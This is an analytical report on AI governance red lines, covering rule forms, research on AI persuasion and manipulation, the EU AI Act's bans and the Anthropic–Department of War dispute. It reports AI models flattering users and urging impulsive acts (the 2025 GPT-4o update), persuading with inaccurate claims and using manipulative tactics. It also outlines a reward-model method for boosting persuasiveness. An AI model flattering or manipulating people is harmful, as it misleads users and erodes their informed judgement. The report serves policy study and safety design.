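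The choice of test also changes which dangers are listed. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), workshops run by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, converged on mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's tracked categories don't include mass manipulation or lethal autonomous weapons. Neither easily meets criteria designed for sudden or irremediable harm on an enormous scale, because manipulation can build gradually and an armed drone may kill a few people at a time.

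### Five forms of rule

A "never build" rule suits a capability that people can recognise from its description and that the developer can do without. The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons is a rule of this kind. Such rules tend to fail at the edge of the definition, because a developer can build everything except the forbidden last component and still claim to have complied.

Some promises sound absolute but are conditional. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two most senior executives wrote in November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Under this promise, OpenAI could still build superintelligence if it believed that humans would stay in control.

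A "do not optimise for" rule forbids developers from rewarding a model for a capability or choosing between versions of a model because of it. Engineers can follow the rule without knowing how the model will turn out. It usually fails because the model gains the capability in another way, as when Claude Mythos Preview became a strong hacker without any training on security tasks. Rewarding a related outcome can also produce the capability. For example, a team that never rewards persuasion may reward completed purchases, and the model may learn to pressure customers.

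Most frontier safety frameworks use rules of the form "Do not pass a threshold without safeguards." Such rules often fail because the developer leaves the threshold or the safeguards vague until a model arrives, and then has to define them when it already wants to proceed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that threshold definitions are still largely qualitative.

OpenAI's 2025 framework shows the problem with promising safeguards before defining them. The company promised to halt further development at its most dangerous level, called Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In August 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model looked as if it might be Critical at hacking, the company was still defining new security requirements, according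 to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused some training, and the new requirements may be good, but nobody could compare them with a standard that the company had set before it had a model to release.

A threshold can also use a poor measure. In its November proposal for industry-wide limits, OpenAI suggested relying partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other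 evaluations, which would help if they detect those improvements.

"Build only for a stated purpose" lets a developer create a specialised capability for one job, such as finding flaws in its own software. The usual failure is drift, because the purpose is recorded only in a document and a new manager can redirect the model's skill without retraining it. In their work on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest limiting where a system operates, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. A flaw-finding system that can read only one company's code and has no internet connection is hard to use against outsiders unless someone changes the set-up.

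"Do not supply for a stated use" is a use restriction rather than an avoidance rule. It often fails because the supplier can't see what the customer does, especially when the customer works through a reseller or on a classified network. Training the model to refuse is only a partial fix. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how AI developers could reassure rival states, distinguishes a guarantee that a system lacks a capability from a guarantee that it won't use the capability even when its operator asks. According to the paper, the second guarantee is difficult to keep because users have often got systems to behave in ways that developers tried to prevent.

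### Rewriting a vague rule

Suppose a company promises "no harmful persuasion". An engineer who wants to reward a shopping assistant for completed sales can't tell whether the promise forbids it. Nor does it say whether the company is restricting its training, its products or its customers, or who settles a disagreement about "harmful". The following is an illustrative rewrite:

> We will not train a model, or choose between versions of a model, using any measure of how far it changes people's beliefs, attitudes, votes or purchases. Nor will we use a stand-in, such as length of conversation, if we have reason to expect that it rewards the same behaviour. This rule covers every model we own and every stage of training, and it binds our contractors and any customers who train models through our service. The safety team may train a model this way to study the risk, on isolated machines and with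 adult volunteers who have consented, but must delete the model within 90 days. The head of safety decides doubtful cases, and the board's safety committee must approve each exception in writing before training begins. We record the objective of every training run before it starts and keep the record for five years. An outside auditor inspects a random sample twice a year, and we publish the number of exceptions and breaches.

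The first clause bans an act rather than a harm, so staff can follow it without agreeing on what manipulation is. This makes the rule too broad, because it also stops the company from training a model to persuade people with true and relevant reasons. A company could add an exception for such persuasion, but then somebody would have to decide which reasons are relevant, and most of the old vagueness would return.

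The clause on stand-ins is deliberately the least exact. Without it, a product team could comply with the wording and still get a persuasive model by rewarding sales. Applying the clause requires the head of safety to make some judgement calls, which is why the rule needs a named decision-maker. In OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. The illustrative rule gives the board committee a veto over exceptions because the company's executives are also responsible for its revenue.

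Keeping the records in the fifth clause would add little work for a company that already documents its training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. That documentation could include a statement of what each run rewards. An auditor could use the statement to see what the company trained for, but would need separate tests to measure how persuasive the model became.

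### Three candidates

**Training a model to maximise attitude change** could let a political campaign, a fraudster or the developer itself change what large numbers of people believe by whatever means work best. Karnofsky's related tripwire is a dramatic increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured, for example, by the number of voters who switch candidates per dollar spent. Professional persuaders can already write fluently, so the added risk comes from the reward, which is the same whether a true or a misleading argument changes someone's mind.

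A developer can leave out this reward without losing much general ability. A health service may want a chatbot that convinces patients to take their medicine, but it can get much of the benefit from a model trained to be accurate, clear and responsive to patients' worries. A developer that refuses to train for attitude change avoids being responsible for the technique, though it can't stop rivals from using it, and researchers have already done so in experiments. An auditor can find a breach in the training records, but probably not by talking to the model, since models become somewhat more persuasive as they get larger, even without this reward.

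These answers support the wording "do not optimise for" rather than "never build", because the developer can't keep all persuasive ability out of a general model. If the developer worries about the ability that remains, it can add a threshold.

**A target-selection module for an armed drone** lets a machine kill someone whom no person decided to kill. A military customer could use it this way, and so could anyone who captures or copies the system. Recognising people and vehicles in video is a general skill with many civilian uses, but this module turns recognition into a decision to attack. The module is a separate piece of engineering, so a company can decline to build it without making its other models any worse.

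Safeguards can reduce mistakes, but better accuracy doesn't address the moral objection in the 2018 pledge, which was that people should make decisions to kill and answer for them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the AI in a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area before it attacks, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. A module that respects every no-strike zone still selects which people to kill.

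A government may reply that it needs the module for defence, and the procedure can't settle that serious disagreement about values. It may also say that other suppliers will build the module, but that is a weak answer to an argument based on the developer's responsibility. Staff would probably notice a breach of the rule, because the project would need its own contract, test data and hardware, although secrecy might hide it from the public.

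A developer that accepts the moral objection should choose "never build" for the module and "do not supply for a stated use" for its general vision models, since a customer could use them to build the same thing. A developer that accepts the government's argument might build a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve, under a "build only for a stated purpose" rule. The published tests don't lead to a ban. A single drone strike is far below OpenAI's severity threshold, and the World Economic Forum group's sample red line against physical attacks on humans includes a possible exception for authorised military applications that comply with the laws of war.

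**Automatic discovery of software flaws.** Criminals or a hostile state could find flaws and exploit them before anyone can repair them. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and defenders have to do it too. Turning the flaw into a working attack, repeatedly and without expert help, contributes more to this harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold has a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra meets the threshold because the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance.

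Refusing to build models that can attack software would have serious drawbacks. Evidence from Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 suggests that attack skill grows along with programming skill, so a developer that refused all of it might have to stop improving its models at programming. Defenders also have a strong claim to the capability, and open-weight models have been only months behind the leading models. But testers can measure this capability fairly directly by giving a model real software and checking whether its attacks work, which is harder to do for persuasion.

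The rule "Do not pass a threshold without safeguards" fits best. The developer should set the threshold and the required safeguards before training, and give only vetted defenders access to capabilities above it. If the developer also makes a specialised version for them, that version needs a "build only for a stated purpose" rule with tight limits on what it can access.

The form of the rule can change if one answer changes. If researchers found a way to teach programming without teaching attack skill, a developer could refuse to train for attacks while giving up much less, and "do not optimise for" would become a reasonable rule for its general models. The developer would still have to decide whether defenders needed a specialised model.

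## Persuasion and manipulation

The persuasion rule suggested above doesn't depend on a definition of manipulation, which people find hard to agree on. Recent experiments have made agreement harder, because the models that changed the most minds did so mainly by making factual claims, as an honest adviser does, but many of those claims were wrong.

### Where giving reasons ends

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which takes advantage of cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide. A model can manipulate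 without lying, for instance by exploiting a lonely user's fear of losing its company.

Many philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by judging an output by its likely effects. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, also leave intent out of their definition. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although Google did not intend to persuade him of this.

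A harmful process can occur without a harmful outcome, and vice versa. A fitness coach may shame a client into exercise that does him good, and someone may, for good reasons, give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. El-Sayed and colleagues think manipulation is wrong in itself, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong, and they want developers to pay more attention to the process. The process is also easier to check, since a developer can read its model's transcripts but rarely finds out what users did next.

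The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply in practice. The fitness coach who insults a client probably also mentions the proven health benefits of exercise in the same conversation. Selective use of true facts is even harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer twelve accurate facts about a pension fund's past returns but leaves out the exit fee. Every sentence is accurate, yet the whole arguably misrepresents the fund. A tester can catch this only by knowing what the chatbot omitted and whether it would have mattered to this customer.

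People expect a barrister or a campaigner to present one side, so they discount what they hear. The same one-sided selection of facts is more misleading when it comes from an assistant they have consulted for advice, because they don't expect the assistant to take a side.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In three studies, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a second model to check the accuracy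 of 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The table shows what happened when they changed one thing at a time. All figures are percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a scoring model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
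| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times more training compute | +1.6 | Higher, if chat training stays the same |
| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |

Personalisation, which many people had feared most, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point, even when the model knew the person's age, party and reasons for their view. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence worked better than prompting it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

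More persuasive models tended to make more mistakes, but the mistakes don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more convincing. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The team estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of settings, against 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations with those settings contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

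### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

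| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance. After the team adjusted for luck, no individual did better than the models' average.

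The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over it, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Whether this result shows manipulation depends partly on why the number of claims matters, and the team offers three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular person, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the third case the model would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which counts as manipulation on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim were true. The data don't show which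 explanation is right. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, so it gave them little protection.

In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. The money was real but the amounts were very small, and people may be harder to persuade about a monthly donation or a vote.

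### Whether models try

In nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Google DeepMind measured its models' ability and tendency to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health, and uses decisions with real stakes as well as opinion surveys. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the models used manipulative tactics most often when researchers explicitly told them to. The models were least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so a developer can't test a model on investments and assume that the result holds for elections.

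In 2025, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested only whether AI models would attempt persuasion. One model played the persuader and another the listener, and many leading models were willing to argue for harmful positions when told to. Such tests are cheap because they need no human volunteers, but a simulated listener can't show whether a person would have changed their mind.

### What is left after ten months

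In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The 2026 team contacted people again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the model about Save the Children were no more likely to donate to the charity from a new £1 bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser.

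So a small but real effect remains after a single conversation. Its importance outside an experiment depends on how many such conversations people have. These participants were paid to discuss policy with a stranger for 15 minutes, which few voters would do unpaid. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run them already have the attention that a political campaign would struggle to get. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

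### Building the skill on purpose

The scoring method in the 2025 study shows how little it takes to deliberately train a chatbot to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations, with data on how much each one changed the listener's mind. They used these to train a version of GPT-4o as a "reward model" that predicts how persuasive a reply will be at a given point in a conversation. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose which to send.

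With this method, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop increased its shift from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading closed models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the replies each model offered were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

The method also leaves the chatbot unchanged. All the persuasive skill is in the scoring model, which users never interact with. A company that had promised only that it wouldn't train its chatbot for persuasion could use this method and still claim to have kept its promise.

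### Building it by accident

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of absurd flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the company's own account, the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Afterwards it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

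El-Sayed and colleagues count reinforcing a belief as a form of influence, along with changing one. Flattery can therefore influence people even when it leaves them believing what they already believed. For someone with a delusion or a reckless plan, this reinforcement can be more dangerous than a change of belief.

Engagement is an even less reliable target than approval. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft's Asian operation and now belongs to a separate company. Its designers optimised it for conversational turns per session, and it reached 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. A user who keeps coming back and trusts the chatbot is easier to persuade, even if the chatbot was never rewarded for changing users' minds. They imagine a virtual partner that recommends whichever restaurant has paid for the mention.

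OpenAI may also have made the newer GPT-4o in the table above more persuasive by accident. The 3.5-point gain came entirely from changes to post-training and is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Nobody outside the company knows which change was responsible or whether OpenAI noticed. This is a good reason to test persuasiveness after each round of post-training, even at a company that has no interest in selling influence.

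### Barnes's advice

Beth Barnes anticipated the GPT-4o problem in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which she published in 2021 and based largely on ideas from Carl Shulman. She warned that developers who train on "naive customer feedback signals" would get systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their existing misconceptions, even if no one set out to build a persuasive system. Her advice to AI labs was:

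- to avoid fine-tuning models to such feedback
- to prohibit persuasive or manipulative uses of deployed products
- to set a norm of training models to be truthful, neutral and well calibrated, instead of training them towards a particular set of values
- to expand work on truthful systems, especially ones that help people filter what they read
- to support customers whose products help users understand the world.

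More generally, she suggested not building anything too competent at persuasion and not letting people spend too much time with AI systems.

She started from the premise that persuasion is easy to train, because asking people whether they have changed their minds is simpler than checking whether an explanation was correct. She calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. The 2025 study found a measurable effect from fewer than 60,000 conversations.

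Barnes was less successful in predicting how the persuasion would work. She expected models to rely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy or group loyalty, with little need for careful argument. In the experiments, the models did best when they argued from evidence. This doesn't refute her, because the experiments tested single conversations between strangers, and she worried mainly about a companion or assistant that someone uses for months. She gave a 30% chance that such a companion would become feasible well before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

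Her first recommendation has held up best. It rules out only the "naive" use of ratings, so a company can still listen to its users, who are often right that an answer was useless or rude. The company can use ratings to find bad answers and then have someone competent decide what a better answer would be, though this is slower than feeding the ratings directly into training.

### OpenAI takes persuasion out, Google puts it in

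OpenAI's first frontier safety framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, ten days before the flattering version of GPT-4o came out. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

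*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports the critics' objections. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were dropping risks just as their systems came close to posing them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises the company for leaving persuasion off even its list of categories for further research.

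A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than a chemical attack. OpenAI's own reason was that persuasion did not fit its five criteria.

The point about evaluation has weakened since then, because researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people with fairly consistent results. However, they measured shifts on an opinion scale, and nobody knows how large a shift would be enough to steal an election or ruin someone's life. A company could therefore test for persuasiveness without being able to say what score should stop a release. That justifies not setting a threshold for persuasion yet, but persuasion still belongs on the research list,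 which exists for this kind of risk.

OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European rules. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets out three tiers of ability for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company still thinks monitoring after release addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand.

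Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September of that year. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

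A model that reaches this level needs protection against theft of its parameters. Before releasing it to the public, Google must also add safeguards and document why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the company may weigh whether rivals already offer something similar with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't need this documentation to use the model internally or develop it further. This rule therefore allows Google to build a model, however manipulative, provided that it secures the model and doesn't release it without safeguards.

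OpenAI and Google both seem to have noticed that manipulation causes harm slowly, but they drew different conclusions. OpenAI's criteria prioritise sudden or irreversible harms. Google kept manipulation in its framework but recommends only moderate security, partly because society has time to defend itself. Google's response is better, since someone still needs to measure a slow harm. But Google's threshold is exploratory, and "severe scale" has no number attached, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell when a model has crossed it.

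### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

European law is stricter than either framework but covers less than its reputation suggests. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Its wording on manipulation is close to the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, and it bans a system only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
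2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A chatbot that talks confused pensioners into ruinous investments could fall under this ban even if it never lied to them.

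The bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service and using it, but not to earlier research and development, so a company may legally train the most manipulative model it can and keep it in the laboratory. Selective use of true facts will usually fall outside the bans too. A campaign chatbot that gives voters 37 accurate claims for one side has arguably informed them, and a lawyer would struggle to prove significant harm from one changed vote. Accidental flattery is less clear. An unintended effect is enough for the second condition, but the first requires a "purposefully" manipulative technique, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings has a purpose.

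### A draft rule and four hard cases

The rule drafted earlier banned training a model, or choosing between versions, by how far it changes people's minds. The evidence above suggests three additions. Their wording is illustrative:

> We will not use any measure or prediction of attitude change to choose among a model's replies, or build a scoring model for that purpose. We will not reward a model directly for users' ratings, return visits or time spent. Staff may use this information to find poor answers, but must judge on the merits which answer is better. After every round of post-training, we will instruct the model to argue for a range of positions, and we will check its claims. If the share of accurate claims is lower than in its neutral answers by more than a margin we have published in advance, we will not release the model until we have corrected this.

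The first addition closes the gap that the scoring method exposed. The second puts Barnes's advice in a form that an auditor can check. The third assumes that a general model will be persuasive and sets a condition on how it persuades. This condition won't catch selective use of true facts, but automated fact-checking is cheap enough to run on every version, and a developer that met the condition would remove one of the clearest harms in the experiments. If a company instead set its limit at "more persuasive than a human expert", its models would already exceed it, at least in text.

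**Health campaigns.** A health service wants a chatbot that persuades more parents to vaccinate their children. As with the medicine chatbot, it can train for accuracy and clear answers, but it can't reward the chatbot for each appointment booked. As a result, some children who might have been vaccinated won't be. The argument for accepting this is that a reward for bookings would also favour exaggerating the danger of the disease and playing down the side effects, and parents who found out would have reason to distrust the next campaign. The service can still count bookings to see whether the campaign worked, as long as it doesn't use the count in training.

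**Sales agents.** A shop will want to reward its assistant for sales, but the earlier rule forbids this because sales are a stand-in for persuasion. The shop can instead reward the assistant for describing products correctly, finding one that matches what the customer asked for, and telling the customer when it has nothing suitable. Shops that ignore the rule will probably sell more, which is why it also binds customers who train models through the developer's service. Limiting the length of sales messages may also help, since the models lost their advantage over people when they had to write like people.

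When a student asks an AI debate tutor for the best possible case for a position she may not hold, the answer will be one-sided, but she knows that and asked for it, so the tutor isn't bypassing her judgement. The rule allows this, as it should. The developer can train the tutor on debate coaches' marks for relevance, accuracy and handling of objections, but not on how many listeners switched sides. There is little evidence that such a tutor would make its students dangerously persuasive. The elite debaters who trained with AI for eight hours barely improved, although beginners might gain more.

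**Research on persuasion.** Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from researchers who told models to persuade, and some of them built the scoring model that the rule forbids. A ban without an exception would have prevented this research, so the earlier rule lets the safety team do it and then delete the model. The exception should cover the data too, because anyone with tens of thousands of conversations, each labelled with how much it changed the listener's view, can rebuild the scoring model after it is deleted. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their 2026 experiments and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK's AI Security Institute, because the transcripts often contain personal data and the labelled ones could be used to train persuasive models. Other researchers can check the statistics using the measurements the team released, but they can't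 read the withheld conversations to see whether the models were giving reasons or manipulating.

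## Weapons and military use

Much of a general model's military usefulness, like its persuasiveness, arises without anyone training for it. A model that can describe photographs, translate speech and plan deliveries can also describe drone footage, translate an intercepted call and plan a convoy. A developer can't remove these skills without making the model much less useful to civilians, but it can decline to do the extra work needed to make the model part of a weapon.

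### The work a developer can decline

The clearest example is the target-selection module discussed earlier. A developer can also decline to tune a model on weapons data, such as infrared images of camouflaged vehicles or records of past strikes. The public internet contains little of this material, so the military usually has to supply it, and a developer that receives it knows what the model is for. Refusing this work probably makes the model noticeably worse at finding targets.

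A developer achieves less by refusing to connect its model to a weapon's controls. A model that can operate one software tool can usually operate another, so a contractor with access to the model could write the connection without help from the developer's engineers. Withholding that help doesn't change what the model is capable of.

A developer can also decline to remove a model's refusals. Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for US national security agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version instead in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A developer that trains its public models to refuse questions about weapons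 must decide whether to make a military version that answers them.

### Two grounds for refusing autonomous weapons

A developer can refuse to help with autonomous weapons because current models make too many mistakes, or because a person should decide whether to kill. Better models would remove the first reason but not the second.

Suppose human crews wrongly attack civilians in 2 of every 100 strikes and an autonomous drone does so in 6. Reliability is then a reason to keep the crews. But if the next model of drone does so in only 1 of every 100, a developer that had refused solely because of reliability would have to drop its refusal. The second ground for refusing is that someone must judge that this particular person may be killed, answer for that judgement, and be able to refuse an unlawful order. This ground applies even to a perfectly accurate drone, because nobody would be fulfilling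 those responsibilities.

Unreliability may remain a reason not to build AI for weapons for longer than test scores suggest. Enemies will use decoys and disguises that the testers never thought of. A test result also applies to only one version of a model, and Anthropic has to train a replacement for a Claude model because it can't update one like conventional software. But these are reasons for stricter tests, which a good enough model would eventually pass.

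The argument that a human should make the decision to kill has other weaknesses. A commander who orders a minefield has clearly made a decision, even though she doesn't choose who will step on a mine. Supporters of autonomous weapons can say the same of a commander who sends a drone into an area to attack whatever it finds. But her decision is about the area, and the less she knows about the people in it, the less she has judged whether they may be killed.

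A harder objection is that insisting on a human decision may lead to more deaths. With the improved drone in the example, keeping the crews means one more wrongful attack in every 100 strikes. Someone who holds the second ground can accept those extra wrongful attacks, or can argue that autonomous weapons would make strikes more common. If cheap drones led to 300 strikes instead of 100, an error rate of 1% would mean three wrongful attacks, compared with two in the crews' 100 strikes. Nobody knows whether strikes would increase that much, so the case for requiring a human decision has to depend mostly on the principle.

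A developer should therefore say which reason it relies on. If reliability is its only reason, it should also say in advance what test result would change its position.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons for the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), arguing mainly that AI was not reliable enough for this use. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

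Both limits are use restrictions, and they are weak. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them and can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department were discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

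Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a more reliable model might avoid. But the company also believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, a problem that better models would make worse.

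Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

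Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

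The formal notices, based on two sections of the US Code, reached Anthropic on 4 March. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) treats them as separate authorities in its appeal brief, and it challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

### Two courts, two answers

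On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including those against the section 3252 designation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas.

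*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the appeals court's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on nearly every point.

| Issue | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | An adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" it |
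| Malice | The law concerns covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over contract terms | The law doesn't require malice |
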